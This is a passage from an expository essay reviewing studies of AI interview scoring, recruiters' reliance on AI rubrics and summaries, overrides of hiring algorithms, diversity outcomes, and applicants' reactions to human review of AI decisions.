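| Software, from the résumé | 5.4 | 4.9 | −0.1 |

The AI's scores predicted all three outcomes better than the recruiters' did. Software that only scanned résumés also predicted the first two slightly better than a professional who had listened to the whole interview.

The recruiters could still have noticed things the AI missed, so the most relevant estimate includes both interview scores. Among people with the same AI score, those whom recruiters scored higher were only 0.9 percentage points more likely to get a new job. The standard error was 2.0, so the recruiters may have added something worthwhile, but this estimate doesn't show that they did. Recruiters like these would probably have made the AI's predictions worse if they had overridden it whenever they disagreed.

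None of these scores predicted much. The AI's scores explained about 2% of the variation in who found a new job, and the recruiters' scores explained 0.6%. When one calculation includes both scores, the AI's advantage for new jobs is only marginally significant. Its advantage is clearest for senior job titles, which the researchers hadn't listed as an outcome in advance. A new job within a year is also a doubtful measure of quality, since a good programmer may stay where she is and a mediocre one may move because he applies everywhere.

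The comparison was also somewhat unfair to people. The AI was trained on 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts, so its score resembles the average opinion of many trained raters. Most applicants in the experiment had a score from only one recruiter. Averaging several people's scores removes some of their individual quirks, so a panel of four might have come closer to the AI. All four recruiters scored the same 100 interviews, and their scores agreed fairly well but far from perfectly, with a correlation of 0.66.

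### Habits that made recruiters less accurate

Avery and colleagues looked for reasons the recruiters predicted less well and found three habits that would also matter to anyone reviewing AI scores.

Each interview had five questions. The recruiters' scores for the later answers had correlations above 0.80 with their score for the first, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. Avery and colleagues interpret the recruiters' higher correlations as anchoring on the first answer. But the recruiters' scores for the later answers were just as similar to one another, so the recruiters may instead have formed a general impression of the person and scored every answer to match. Adding their scores for the later questions barely improved the prediction of who would find a job, whereas each additional AI score improved it.

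This makes watching whole recordings seem less valuable. If a recruiter has made up her mind after one answer, she mostly spends the remaining eight minutes confirming her decision. She might do better to skip ahead and check the answer with the most surprising grade.

The recruiters also scored more generously as the day went on, and their scores from late in the day predicted new jobs less well. They were not overworked, since each scored about 250 interviews over 15 days, or roughly 17 a day. Answers were limited to two minutes, so this meant less than three hours of listening a day. Recruiters who review AI scores in long sessions might drift further.

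Finally, the recruiters avoided extreme scores. Nearly half of their scores were between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale. So many candidates tied near the top that the recruiters' top 10% and top 25% had the same cut-off score. An employer using these scores to make a short list would have needed another way to break the ties, and an AI score would be the obvious choice. Recruiters who varied their scores more seemed to predict better, but with only four recruiters this is very weak evidence.

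The two sets of scores would also have produced different shortlists.

| | Men | Black, Hispanic and other underrepresented applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a completed interview | 59% | 32% |
| Recruiters' top 10% | 63% | 30% |
| AI's top 10% | 42% | 42% |

Avery and colleagues emphasise that the AI would have shortlisted more women and minority applicants. But the recruiters' shortlist was close to the mix of people who had completed the interview, and the AI's was much further from it. The difference therefore doesn't show that the recruiters were biased and the AI corrected for it, even though only the recruiters could hear or see the applicants. The AI's scores may reflect ability that recruiters undervalue, or they may favour a way of answering that is more common among women. The scores predicted new jobs about equally well for men and women, but that doesn't settle which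 explanation is right.

### Evaluators who could see the AI's score

In a 2024 experiment, Avery and colleagues showed AI scores to people. They recruited 507 evaluators from the American technology industry, 84% of whom had made or helped make hiring decisions. Each read four web developer applications, including the written interview answers, and rated from 0 to 100 how well each applicant would do the job. The evaluators knew their ratings would help decide who got an offer.

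Evaluators who worked without AI gave an average rating of 73, while the AI gave an average of 31. Evaluators who saw the AI's scores gave an average of 56, which is about 40% of the way from the unaided average to the AI's. Only 8% of their ratings were within five points of the AI's score, so an employer checking for rubber-stamping would find almost none.

Seeing the AI scores still led evaluators to give the typical applicant a lower rating, even though they disagreed with the software nearly every time. If the employer had invited everyone rated at least 60, more than three-quarters of applicants would have qualified without the AI scores, and fewer than half with them. The experiment did not measure how good the applicants really were, so it is unknown whether the scores made the evaluators more accurate.

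The AI scores may have made the ratings fairer to women. Without them, evaluators rated women 2.9 points lower than men. This gap disappeared when the researchers hid applicants' names, which suggests that it came from knowing the applicant's sex. With the AI scores, which were about equal for men and women, the gap was 1.1 points and no longer statistically significant. The drop in the average gap could be due to chance (p = .22), but the drop was clearer among the highest ratings, which matter most for a shortlist (p = .02). The AI scores helped most with evaluators who believed that men are better web developers. These evaluators rated women 5.6 points lower than men without the AI scores, and about the same with them.

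In this case, the software corrected the reviewers. Where they departed from its scores, they still slightly favoured men, since they were more likely to rate a woman below her AI score than a man below his.

Avery and colleagues also simulated what would happen if the employer used the AI scores alone. The share of women among applicants between the 75th and 90th percentiles was about the same as when evaluators saw the scores and made their own ratings, though the individual applicants in that range may have differed.

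## How recruiters use AI at work

In the experiments so far, researchers decided what recruiters saw and when. In ordinary work, a recruiter often sets up the software herself, uses several tools for one vacancy, and reads their output without anyone checking how carefully. Recruiters describe in interviews how they think they work, while company records show whom they actually chose.

### Criteria, rubrics and summaries

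Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals for about an hour each between September and December 2025. Most insisted that they alone made the hiring decisions. One director of recruitment said that his team didn't use AI for any "real decisions".

The same director said his team uses Google's Gemini to transcribe the conversation with the hiring manager about a vacancy and sort it into themes. Before meeting candidates, the team also uses AI to generate the interview questions and the rubric for judging the answers. He said they didn't have to do much after that.

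AI also shapes what people remember of the interview. One recruiter records all his interviews with a note-taking tool, asks its chatbot to summarise the candidate's answers, and puts the summary in the file for the hiring manager. The full transcript is available, but he said people very rarely look at it. Another recruiter asks a bot to summarise a candidate's experience with large clients and copies the answer into the candidate's scorecard.

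Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring because it shapes decisions through tasks that recruiters regard as clerical. This is a problem for human review because a summary, unlike a score, contains no explicit judgment for a reviewer to override. If the summary omits that a candidate once managed thirty people, the candidate looks weaker and the hiring manager doesn't see that anything is missing.

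A bad rubric is even harder to catch, since a recruiter who applies it carefully will reach the wrong result. Planting errors among the scores wouldn't reveal the problem if the experts who check the scores use the same rubric. The director's team once used an AI-written rubric that nobody had reviewed. Its seventh item had nothing to do with the job, so candidates were ranked badly. His recruiters hadn't noticed the item in time, and asked him whether they should have questioned candidates about it.

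However, recruiters who use AI for these tasks don't always give up control. One senior recruiter has an AI agent that approves about 15% of applicants, and she moves these people to the next interview "almost blindly". She still feels in control because the bot follows her instructions. She is partly right, because she chose the rules and accepts responsibility for them. But setting rules is different from reviewing results, and she wouldn't notice if the bot rejected someone by misapplying a rule.

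### Pressure to use AI

Several recruiters had little choice about adopting these tools. One said her company's goals for the following year included using AI to be more productive in every department. Another believed that companies that didn't use it would fail.

Recruiters complained that AI made it so easy to apply that salespeople were applying for jobs as content editors, and they used AI themselves to filter out the irrelevant applications. They had also begun to distrust relevant applications. If a résumé matched the job description perfectly, they suspected that ChatGPT had written it, and one recruiter treated words in bold type as a warning sign.

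Some recruiters therefore fell back on gut instinct, "vibe checks" and a candidate's fit with the company's culture, which they thought AI couldn't judge. One admitted that this left a lot of room for her own bias.

Recruiters already relied on personal impressions before generative AI was common. For *How Process Experts Enable and Constrain Fairness in AI-Driven Hiring*, Fernandez Cruz (2024) interviewed 42 recruiters between October 2020 and August 2021 about using AI to find candidates. The recruiters selectively departed from the AI's recommendations, citing their knowledge of the organisation and their sense of who would fit in.

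### Loss of skill

A recruiter who can't judge an answer without AI can't tell when the AI has misjudged it. Surati and colleagues found signs that some recruiters were losing the ability to judge answers themselves, or never acquiring it. One used AI to explain unfamiliar technologies and write screening questions about them. She said she would know far more if somebody had trained her, and compared herself to a person reading from a prompter. A recruiter with one year's experience was trying to rely less on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it.

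Others had learned from AI. One could now write Excel formulas she had learned from ChatGPT, and the recruiter with the prompter found it easier to talk to technical candidates. Nobody tested their skills, so the only evidence for deskilling is their own impressions. The youngest recruiters may also depend on AI because they are new to the job and beginners need help.

The reported benefits were mixed too. One director said AI saved 60% of the working day. But another recruiter said nobody's placements had "gone through the roof", and that her firm was seeing a lot of turnover among people who had used AI to look better on paper than they were.

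Surati and colleagues interviewed only 22 people. They recruited 19 by writing to 560 people on LinkedIn and found the other three through acquaintances and referrals. They looked for people who used generative AI in hiring, so the study can't show how common these habits are among recruiters in general. Three participants withheld details because of company policy, and the researchers didn't watch anyone work. Still, recruiters have little reason to invent stories about skipping checks, so I would trust those admissions more than their assurances that they are in control.

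### Choosing from an algorithm's list

When software has already assessed the applicants, a recruiting manager has to decide what to make of its assessment before she can make her own decision. In *After the algorithms*, Bursell and Roumbanis (2024) call this "meta-algorithmic judgment". Roumbanis (2025) argues in *On the present-future impact of AI technologies on personnel selection* that such judgements are becoming far more common. All 24 expert recruiters he interviewed saw human bias and inefficiency as the main reasons for using AI, but most expected that it would never fully replace human judgement.

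Bursell and Roumbanis used employment records and job applications from one of Sweden's largest food retailers to study its introduction of algorithmic recruitment. The company already had a diverse workforce and hoped to diversify it further, but diversity fell. The main cause was how managers used the algorithm's output, not bias in the algorithm itself.

Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*, an interview with Bursell, describes a hiring process in which applicants, mostly for checkout and warehouse jobs, filled in a questionnaire about the essential requirements and took a personality test. Some also took a problem-solving test. An algorithm calculated how well each person met the requirements, and recruiting managers received a list of the qualified candidates. People with non-European-sounding names did as well on the tests as others and were fairly represented on the list, but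 the managers then rejected a disproportionate number of them. The managers invited women in proportion to their numbers on the list.

Prejudice alone doesn't explain this, because diversity was greater when recruiters ran the whole process themselves. Bursell suggests that recruiters in the traditional process may create diversity in their own way, even if they don't choose strictly on merit. For example, a store manager might normally look for someone who speaks a language common among customers, but stop doing so when given a ready-made list. This is only a guess, as the study did not establish the reason. The company also didn't assign jobs to the two processes at random, so other differences between the two groups of jobs may have contributed.

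An audit of the algorithm alone, like the one New York requires, would have found little wrong with this system, because the bias entered during human review, which is supposed to remove it.

Records from Denmark are more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025 at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, which employs one of the study's two authors. Lists were fairest by gender when recruiters looked at the AI's recommendations first and then searched the CV database themselves, and less fair when they came from either method alone.

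Two differences from Sweden may matter. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender, so its recruiters had less opportunity to discriminate. They could also add people the AI had missed, while the Swedish managers chose from a finished list. But the Danish recruiters chose which vacancies to use the recommendations for. The study also measured whom they viewed and contacted, because Jobindex doesn't know who was hired.

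### A second judge who thinks like the first

*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) shows that a group's share can fall between the shortlist and the final choice even when the manager choosing is completely unbiased.

In one model, most applicants are men, but the employer makes its software shortlist equal numbers of men and women. The software then has to go further down its ranking of women than of men, so the shortlisted women have lower scores on average. A manager who judges by the same criteria as the software will also rate them lower, and will hire about as many women as she would have without the rule. If her criteria are unrelated to the software's, the scores won't predict her ratings, and about half of her hires will be women.

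To see where real employers fall between these extremes, *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* uses records of 799,108 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight American technology firms. The records showed who passed each stage but contained no scores, so Parasurama and Ipeirotis trained one model to predict who passed the initial screening and another to predict who passed the first interview. The two models' scores had an average correlation of 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

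They then simulated a balanced shortlist for jobs with more male than female applicants.

| | Women among applicants | Women on the shortlist | Women among finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All these jobs | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical jobs | 23% | 50% | 36% |

The balanced shortlist helps, but about half of its effect disappears at the next stage. This result comes from a simulation. None of the firms tried the shortlist, and the "algorithm" is a model of past screening decisions. This setup is fairly realistic because employers usually train screening software on such decisions, which they have much more data on than job performance.

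This mechanism can't easily explain the Swedish result, because the applicants whom managers rejected too often had test results as good as everyone else's. So nobody had lowered the standard to put them on the list.

Similar criteria also limit how much a reviewer can improve accuracy. Suppose the software's ratings and a recruiter's ratings each have a correlation of 0.5 with how well people do the job, and the employer averages the two. If θ is the correlation between the software's ratings and the recruiter's, the average has a correlation with job performance of

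0.5 × √(2 / (1 + θ))

| Correlation between recruiter and software (θ) | Correlation of their average with performance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.43 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

A recruiter who always agrees with the software adds nothing, however good her judgement is. If both mark people down for long pauses, she repeats the software's mistake, but if the software misjudges pauses and she misjudges accents, each can partly make up for the other's errors. Parasurama and Ipeirotis similarly prove that in two-stage hiring, for a given accuracy of the software and the manager, the people hired are generally better when the two agree less.

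The condition about accuracy is important. Tom, the invented reviewer who overrides at random, is perfectly independent of the software and also useless.

Recruiters who use AI-written rubrics and summaries will probably agree with AI scores more often, because they apply similar criteria to the same selected facts. An employer might find this agreement reassuring, even though it means the recruiter's second opinion has become less informative.

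One remedy is to train the software on job performance instead of managers' past choices. Parasurama and Ipeirotis also propose software that looks for strong candidates whom the manager is likely to overlook. They admit this may be hard to sell, because managers often expect an AI tool to reproduce their own decisions.

### Managers who overrode a job test

Some of the best evidence on whether recruiters' independent judgement is any good is older than generative AI. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for simple service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. Applicants answered online questions about their skills, their personality and how they would handle situations at work. An algorithm then rated them green (the best), yellow or red. HR managers saw the rating and were encouraged to use it, but could hire whomever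 they liked.

After the companies introduced the test, new employees stayed about 25% longer. This mattered to the companies because workers spent their first weeks in paid training, and half left within 99 days.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an "exception" each time a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool was not hired, or a red applicant ahead of a yellow or green one. They divided this count by the largest number possible to get an exception rate. For example, a manager who has six green and four yellow applicants and hires two greens and one yellow makes four exceptions, because the yellow was hired ahead of four greens. The largest number possible is 18, from hiring three yellows, so the exception rate is 4/18, or 22%.

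That is the average rate in the study. Choosing at random from a typical pool would have produced a rate of about 32%, so managers made roughly two-thirds as many exceptions as they would have by ignoring the test completely.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, according to a comparison of 445 managers and 91,000 people hired after the test was introduced. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with stays about 6% shorter, or roughly six days for a typical worker. The test also helped less where exceptions were common. It lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above it.

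The records don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant turned the job down and the manager had to hire a yellow one. But the pattern was the same in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely.

Managers might also have had good reasons that the test couldn't capture, such as a terrible interview with a green applicant. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at higher-rated applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens who had lost out to a red applicant stayed 14% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them, and yellows who had lost out to a red stayed 12% longer. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed about 4% longer, which could be chance. Managers also weren't giving up length of service for faster workers. In the six companies that recorded output per hour,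 managers who made more exceptions didn't hire more productive people.

The most likely explanation is that many of these overrides were mistakes or favouritism. This doesn't mean every override was wrong or that managers should have had no discretion. No company hired strictly by the test, so the study has the same gap as the call-centre experiment. Managers who made few exceptions may also have been better at their jobs in other ways.

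The result may not carry over to AI interviews, either. The test's developers had chosen questions by checking which answers predicted success in this kind of work. An interview scorer that uses an AI-written rubric may have no such evidence behind it, and overriding a score that predicts poorly does less harm. The jobs were also simple, and Hoffman and colleagues note that managers may know more useful things about candidates for complex jobs. These managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn from a bad choice.

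### Where recruiters and records agree

The records support recruiters' claim that they have the final say. Managers often overrode the job test when hiring, the Swedish managers rejected people the algorithm had approved, and recruiters at Jobindex could ignore its recommendations.

This seems to conflict with recruiters' accounts of trusting filters and summaries without checking them, and with the recruiters on micro1's platform who worked from the grades. Both could be true if recruiters readily question which candidates the software picks but seldom question the information it gives about them. This is a hypothesis, since the studies cover different companies, countries and kinds of software, but it would explain how recruiters can feel in control while AI supplies most of what they know about candidates.

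The clearest disagreement is about the value of a recruiter's instinct. Recruiters say their feel for people and culture is what they add to the software. In the job-test study, managers who more often departed from the test hired people who left sooner, and in Sweden the managers' choices made the process less diverse. The Danish records are the main counterexample, but those recruiters couldn't see names or faces, which instinctive judgments often depend on.

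Some of what recruiters describe doesn't appear in company records. The records begin with a list or a score, after someone has already written the criteria. They also don't show whether recruiters are losing their skills. An employer could fill part of this gap with little effort by saving the AI's draft of each rubric with the final version and logging how often anyone opens a transcript. If nobody changes the drafts or opens the transcripts, the recruiter's final decision is based almost entirely on the software's account of the candidate.

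## How applicants react to a human decision-maker

A rejected applicant usually gets a short email and can't see whether anyone opened her transcript. Whatever she knows about the reviewer comes from the employer. Experiments on applicants therefore measure how much human control people believe there was (perceived oversight), which may be quite different from how much there actually was.

Employers have good reason to care how applicants perceive the selection process. Zhao and Wei cite Hausknecht and colleagues' analysis of 86 samples, in which applicants who thought better of a selection process also found the employer more attractive and were more willing to recommend it or accept an offer. Some people may not apply. Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, suggest that language models may affect hiring most before any screening, by changing who applies.

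### Adding a manager to an AI decision

The most direct support for the idea that a human legitimises the system comes from Zhou, Li and Cao (2026), who ran two studies that combined different research methods. According to Zhao and Wei's summary, people reacted better to the employer when a human manager reviewed the AI's rejection. Zhao and Wei don't give an effect size or say whether the rejections were real or whether the manager ever reversed one. The title of Zhou, Li and Cao's paper refers to "rejected applicant reactions", so the participants presumably stayed rejected. If so, the review improved their view of the employer without changing their result.

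Zhao and Wei conclude that the finding supports substantive review rather than "a decorative approval button". This doesn't follow from their result, which compares having a review with having none. To show that applicants want substantive review, a study would also have to include a decorative one and find that it worked less well.

The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes an experiment by Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler. Nearly 250 people completed an online job-application exercise and were then accepted or rejected. The researchers attributed the decision to an algorithm, a hiring manager, or a hiring manager using an algorithm. This attribution did not seem to affect how fair participants rated the decision. Piercy had expected the hiring manager using an algorithm to do best.

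However, the experiment had only about 80 people for each decision-maker, so it would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Adding a manager could still have a modest benefit.

Piercy and Baumler also told some participants that the decision-maker had made 1,000 decisions and was known to be unbiased. This claim raised fairness ratings for a manager, with or without an algorithm, but lowered them for an algorithm alone.

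So the manager may have helped after all, by making the employer's claim believable. Participants had no more evidence that the manager was unbiased than they had for the algorithm. An employer whose software is biased could take advantage of this by attributing the software's record to the recruiters who use it. But each combination of decision-maker and claim averaged at most about 40 people, so this result needs repeating with a larger group.

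Piercy concludes that employers probably do better by saying little about their use of AI, "whether or not that is the just thing to do". But he and Baumler found that it helped to give applicants a reason for the decision, such as a qualification that they lacked and others had.

### A human or an explanation

A larger experiment, *Rejected by an AI?* (2025), compared the value of giving applicants a reason with the value of having a human involved. In it, 921 people in Austria imagined that they were Ms or Mr Huber, an applicant for a senior marketing manager job. The application had been unpleasant, with interview questions that felt too personal, and had ended in a rejection email.

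Half the participants read that an AI chatbot had conducted the interview and chosen who would advance, and the other half read that a human recruiter had done both. Within each half, some received no explanation, while others read that the successful candidates had at least 15 years of experience in the field and had also worked in senior management and in the industry. They all then rated the employer on several five-point scales. The table shows how willing they were to recommend the employer.

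| Who interviewed and decided | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.49 | 1.86 |
| Human recruiter | 1.75 | 1.94 |

A human recruiter scored 0.26 points higher than the AI when neither gave an explanation, and 0.08 points higher when both did. An AI that gave an explanation scored slightly higher than a human who gave none.

Results for the fairness of the decision were similar. Participants rated the AI's decision 1.86 on average without an explanation and 2.18 with one, the same as the human's decision without one. The explanation made significantly more difference after an AI decision than after a human one on two of the four scales, the fairness of the decision and how respectfully participants felt treated. On the other two, the difference in the explanation's effect could be due to chance.

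None of this made people happy with the employer. The highest average on any scale was 2.32, well below the midpoint of 3, and it was for the fairness of the process when a human recruiter gave an explanation. The unpleasant interview in the story is probably much of the reason the ratings were so low.

No participant in the experiment read about an AI and a human working together, so it doesn't show what a reviewer adds to an AI decision. It also changed the interviewer along with the decision-maker, so part of the human's advantage may come from having a person ask the questions. Applicants in the call-centre experiment, where AI asked the questions and recruiters decided, might have reacted differently from either group in Austria.

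On this evidence, a real explanation looks like a better choice for an employer than a nominal reviewer. It costs little and gives the applicant something to dispute. If Ms Huber has 16 years of experience in the field, she can write back and say so, whereas "a member of our team reviewed your application" gives her nothing to respond to. But participants couldn't tell whether the explanation was the true reason for the decision, and an invented one might have pleased them just as much.

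### "In-depth" human screening

*The Impact of Algorithmic Resume Screening on Applicants' Perceptions* reports three experiments that found a clearer preference for humans. Participants imagined applying for a job at a fictional company. The job advertisement said either that AI software would evaluate their CV and select candidates automatically, or that the HR team would do so. In the second and third experiments, participants also received an imaginary acceptance or rejection.

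The table shows how much higher or lower average ratings were with AI screening than with human screening. The scales ran from 1 to 7, and the differences are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

| | First experiment (249 people) | Second experiment (210 people) | Third experiment (392 US job seekers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the company would treat people as objects | +0.74 | +0.76 | +0.58 |
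| Attractiveness of the company | −0.46 | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| Intention to speak badly of the company | +0.58 | +0.86 | +0.56 |

These differences are moderate and hardly varied between accepted and rejected participants, so people weren't just blaming the software for bad news. In the second experiment, people who already disliked AI felt more strongly that they were being treated as objects, but the third and largest experiment didn't confirm this.

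However, the advertisement for human screening promised an "in-depth screening" by the HR team, while the AI version promised nothing about depth. Participants may have liked the promise of thoroughness as much as the promise of human screeners. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each application when they worked without software, which few applicants would call in-depth. An employer could still advertise such a review as "in-depth", and applicants would have no way to check.

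Applicants to hotels and tourism companies seem to have the same preference. *Artificial intelligence-based employee selection in tourism and hospitality* (Shi, Leung and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with imagined scenarios and one qualitative study. Applicants generally saw human recruiters as more just and more inclusive than AI, and this made the employer more attractive.

Shi and colleagues advise employers to prioritise human oversight, but their experiments compared selection by AI with selection by humans. Someone who prefers a human recruiter to a machine won't necessarily be satisfied with a machine that a human supervises.

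They also found that women favoured AI for screening résumés, while men were more receptive to AI interviews. The Austrian experiment fits the finding on interviews, since women gave lower ratings than men and the gap was wider when an AI had interviewed and decided. But naming AI as the evaluator didn't put women off more than men in either of the field experiments by Avery and colleagues, so employers can't use these stated preferences to predict who will drop out.

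### When people would rather hear it from a machine

A human decision-maker can also make bad news harder to accept. Chao and Choi (2026) ran six experiments in which more than 2,500 people imagined decisions at work. Participants accepted bad news more readily from AI than from a human. In the paper's example, an employee works for months towards a promotion and doesn't get it. If her manager made the decision, she may suspect office politics or question the manager's judgement.

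An outside applicant has no history with the recruiter, so she has less cause to suspect a grudge. This might explain why the result differs from those on résumé screening. But the suspicion isn't limited to promotions. *Rejected by an AI?* cites research by Mirowska and Mesnet in which rejected applicants thought an AI decision was fair because they expected software to be more objective and to consider only what mattered for the job. It also cites several studies that found no difference in perceived fairness, and others in which AI did better than humans.

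Applicants may want different things from a decision. *The Impact of Algorithmic Resume Screening on Applicants' Perceptions* describes a study by Noble and colleagues in which applicants rated software lower than humans on every aspect of fairness except consistency. Applicants who mainly fear favouritism may therefore prefer software, while those who worry that it will overlook what is unusual about them may want a person. An employer that knows its applicants could emphasise whichever they prefer.

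Who makes a decision sometimes has little effect on how people react to it. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues studied 329 people who were assigned topics for a university course. The procedure was the same for everyone, but some participants believed a lecturer had assigned the topics and others believed an AI had. Their reactions depended on whether they liked the outcome, not on who they thought had decided.

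This design is useful because only the description changed. But a job rejection, unlike a course topic, is a judgement of the person who receives it, so people may care more about who makes the decision.

### What people do when a job is at stake

Nobody was really rejected in the Austrian and ToliOrg experiments. Piercy and Baumler's participants came a little closer, because they completed an application before receiving a decision, but that was still an exercise. People who only imagine a rejection don't face its consequences, such as worrying about rent or seeing a friend get the job instead.

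This could bias the results in either direction. *The Impact of Algorithmic Resume Screening on Applicants’ Perceptions* suggests that reactions may be stronger when something real is at stake. It also notes that words such as "AI" and "HR" in the advertisement may have prompted participants to answer in a certain way. Someone who reads one paragraph about a company, half of it about software, has little else to base an opinion on, whereas a real applicant also knows about the pay and the commute.

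Field evidence suggests that telling applicants a human will decide has little effect on what they do. In Avery and colleagues' 2026 experiment, real applicants were about as likely to complete a recorded interview whether they expected the hiring team or AI to judge it. Most call-centre applicants who could choose their interviewer chose the AI, although they knew a recruiter would decide.

Neither result contradicts the surveys outright. An applicant can find AI evaluation unfair and still complete the interview because she needs the job. She may then complain to her friends, as the ToliOrg participants expected to do, and the completion rate won't show it. Zhao and Wei also describe a survey by GuangJun Zhao and colleagues of 438 people in China and Pakistan who said they had recently had AI video interviews. The survey had no comparison group interviewed by humans, so it can't show what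 a human would have changed.

Evidence is missing on how real applicants react after a real rejection. An employer could collect it cheaply by surveying the people it turns down, but it would need responses from those who usually ignore its emails as well as those angry enough to answer.

### How an employer could gain from nominal review

Suppose mentioning a reviewer does improve applicants' opinion of the employer. In the earlier calculations, the invented employer's software rejected 800 of 1,000 candidates, and Nora needed 40 hours to review those rejections. She would reverse 44 of them, and the employer could truthfully tell each of the 756 people still rejected that a recruiter had reviewed their application.

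A less honest employer could skip the review and send the same sentence to all 800 applicants. None of them could tell from the email that the review hadn't happened, including the 44 whom Nora would have invited, who would get the same rejection as everyone else. The employer would save a week of Nora's time, and its applicants would think no less of it unless someone found out.

Applicants therefore respond better to an employer that announces a human review, whether or not it carries one out. This gives employers a motive to make the review nominal, but it isn't evidence that any particular employer does this. An employer may mention its reviewers because they do read the transcripts.

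The strength of the motive is also uncertain. Zhou, Li and Cao found a benefit from a manager's review, but Piercy and Baumler didn't. Most of the other experiments compared a human with an AI instead of testing the two together. An employer that pays for nominal review purely to please applicants might gain little, although it could still have legal reasons for naming a reviewer.

Applicants who respond well to a human reviewer may have good reason to. A person can notice that a recording cut out halfway through, and she can listen to an applicant's objections. Someone who reads that a manager reviewed her rejection may reasonably conclude that a second check took place and that there is somebody to write to. If the manager only clicked "confirm", the employer misled the applicant.

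An experiment could measure how much of the benefit depends on these expectations without deceiving anyone. An employer would have a recruiter review every rejection, then randomly vary how much it told applicants about the review. The first group would get only the decision. The second would also learn that a recruiter had reviewed it. The third would also learn how long the review took, what the recruiter looked at, and how many rejections she had reversed that month. If the third group reacted worse than the second, it would mean that the second group had imagined a more careful review than they got.

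An employer could give a random half of its rejected applicants the name of a recruiter who would reconsider the decision if they pointed out a mistake. It could then count how many people wrote and how many decisions changed, and check whether those who wrote and were still rejected had a higher opinion of the employer than those who had nobody to write to.
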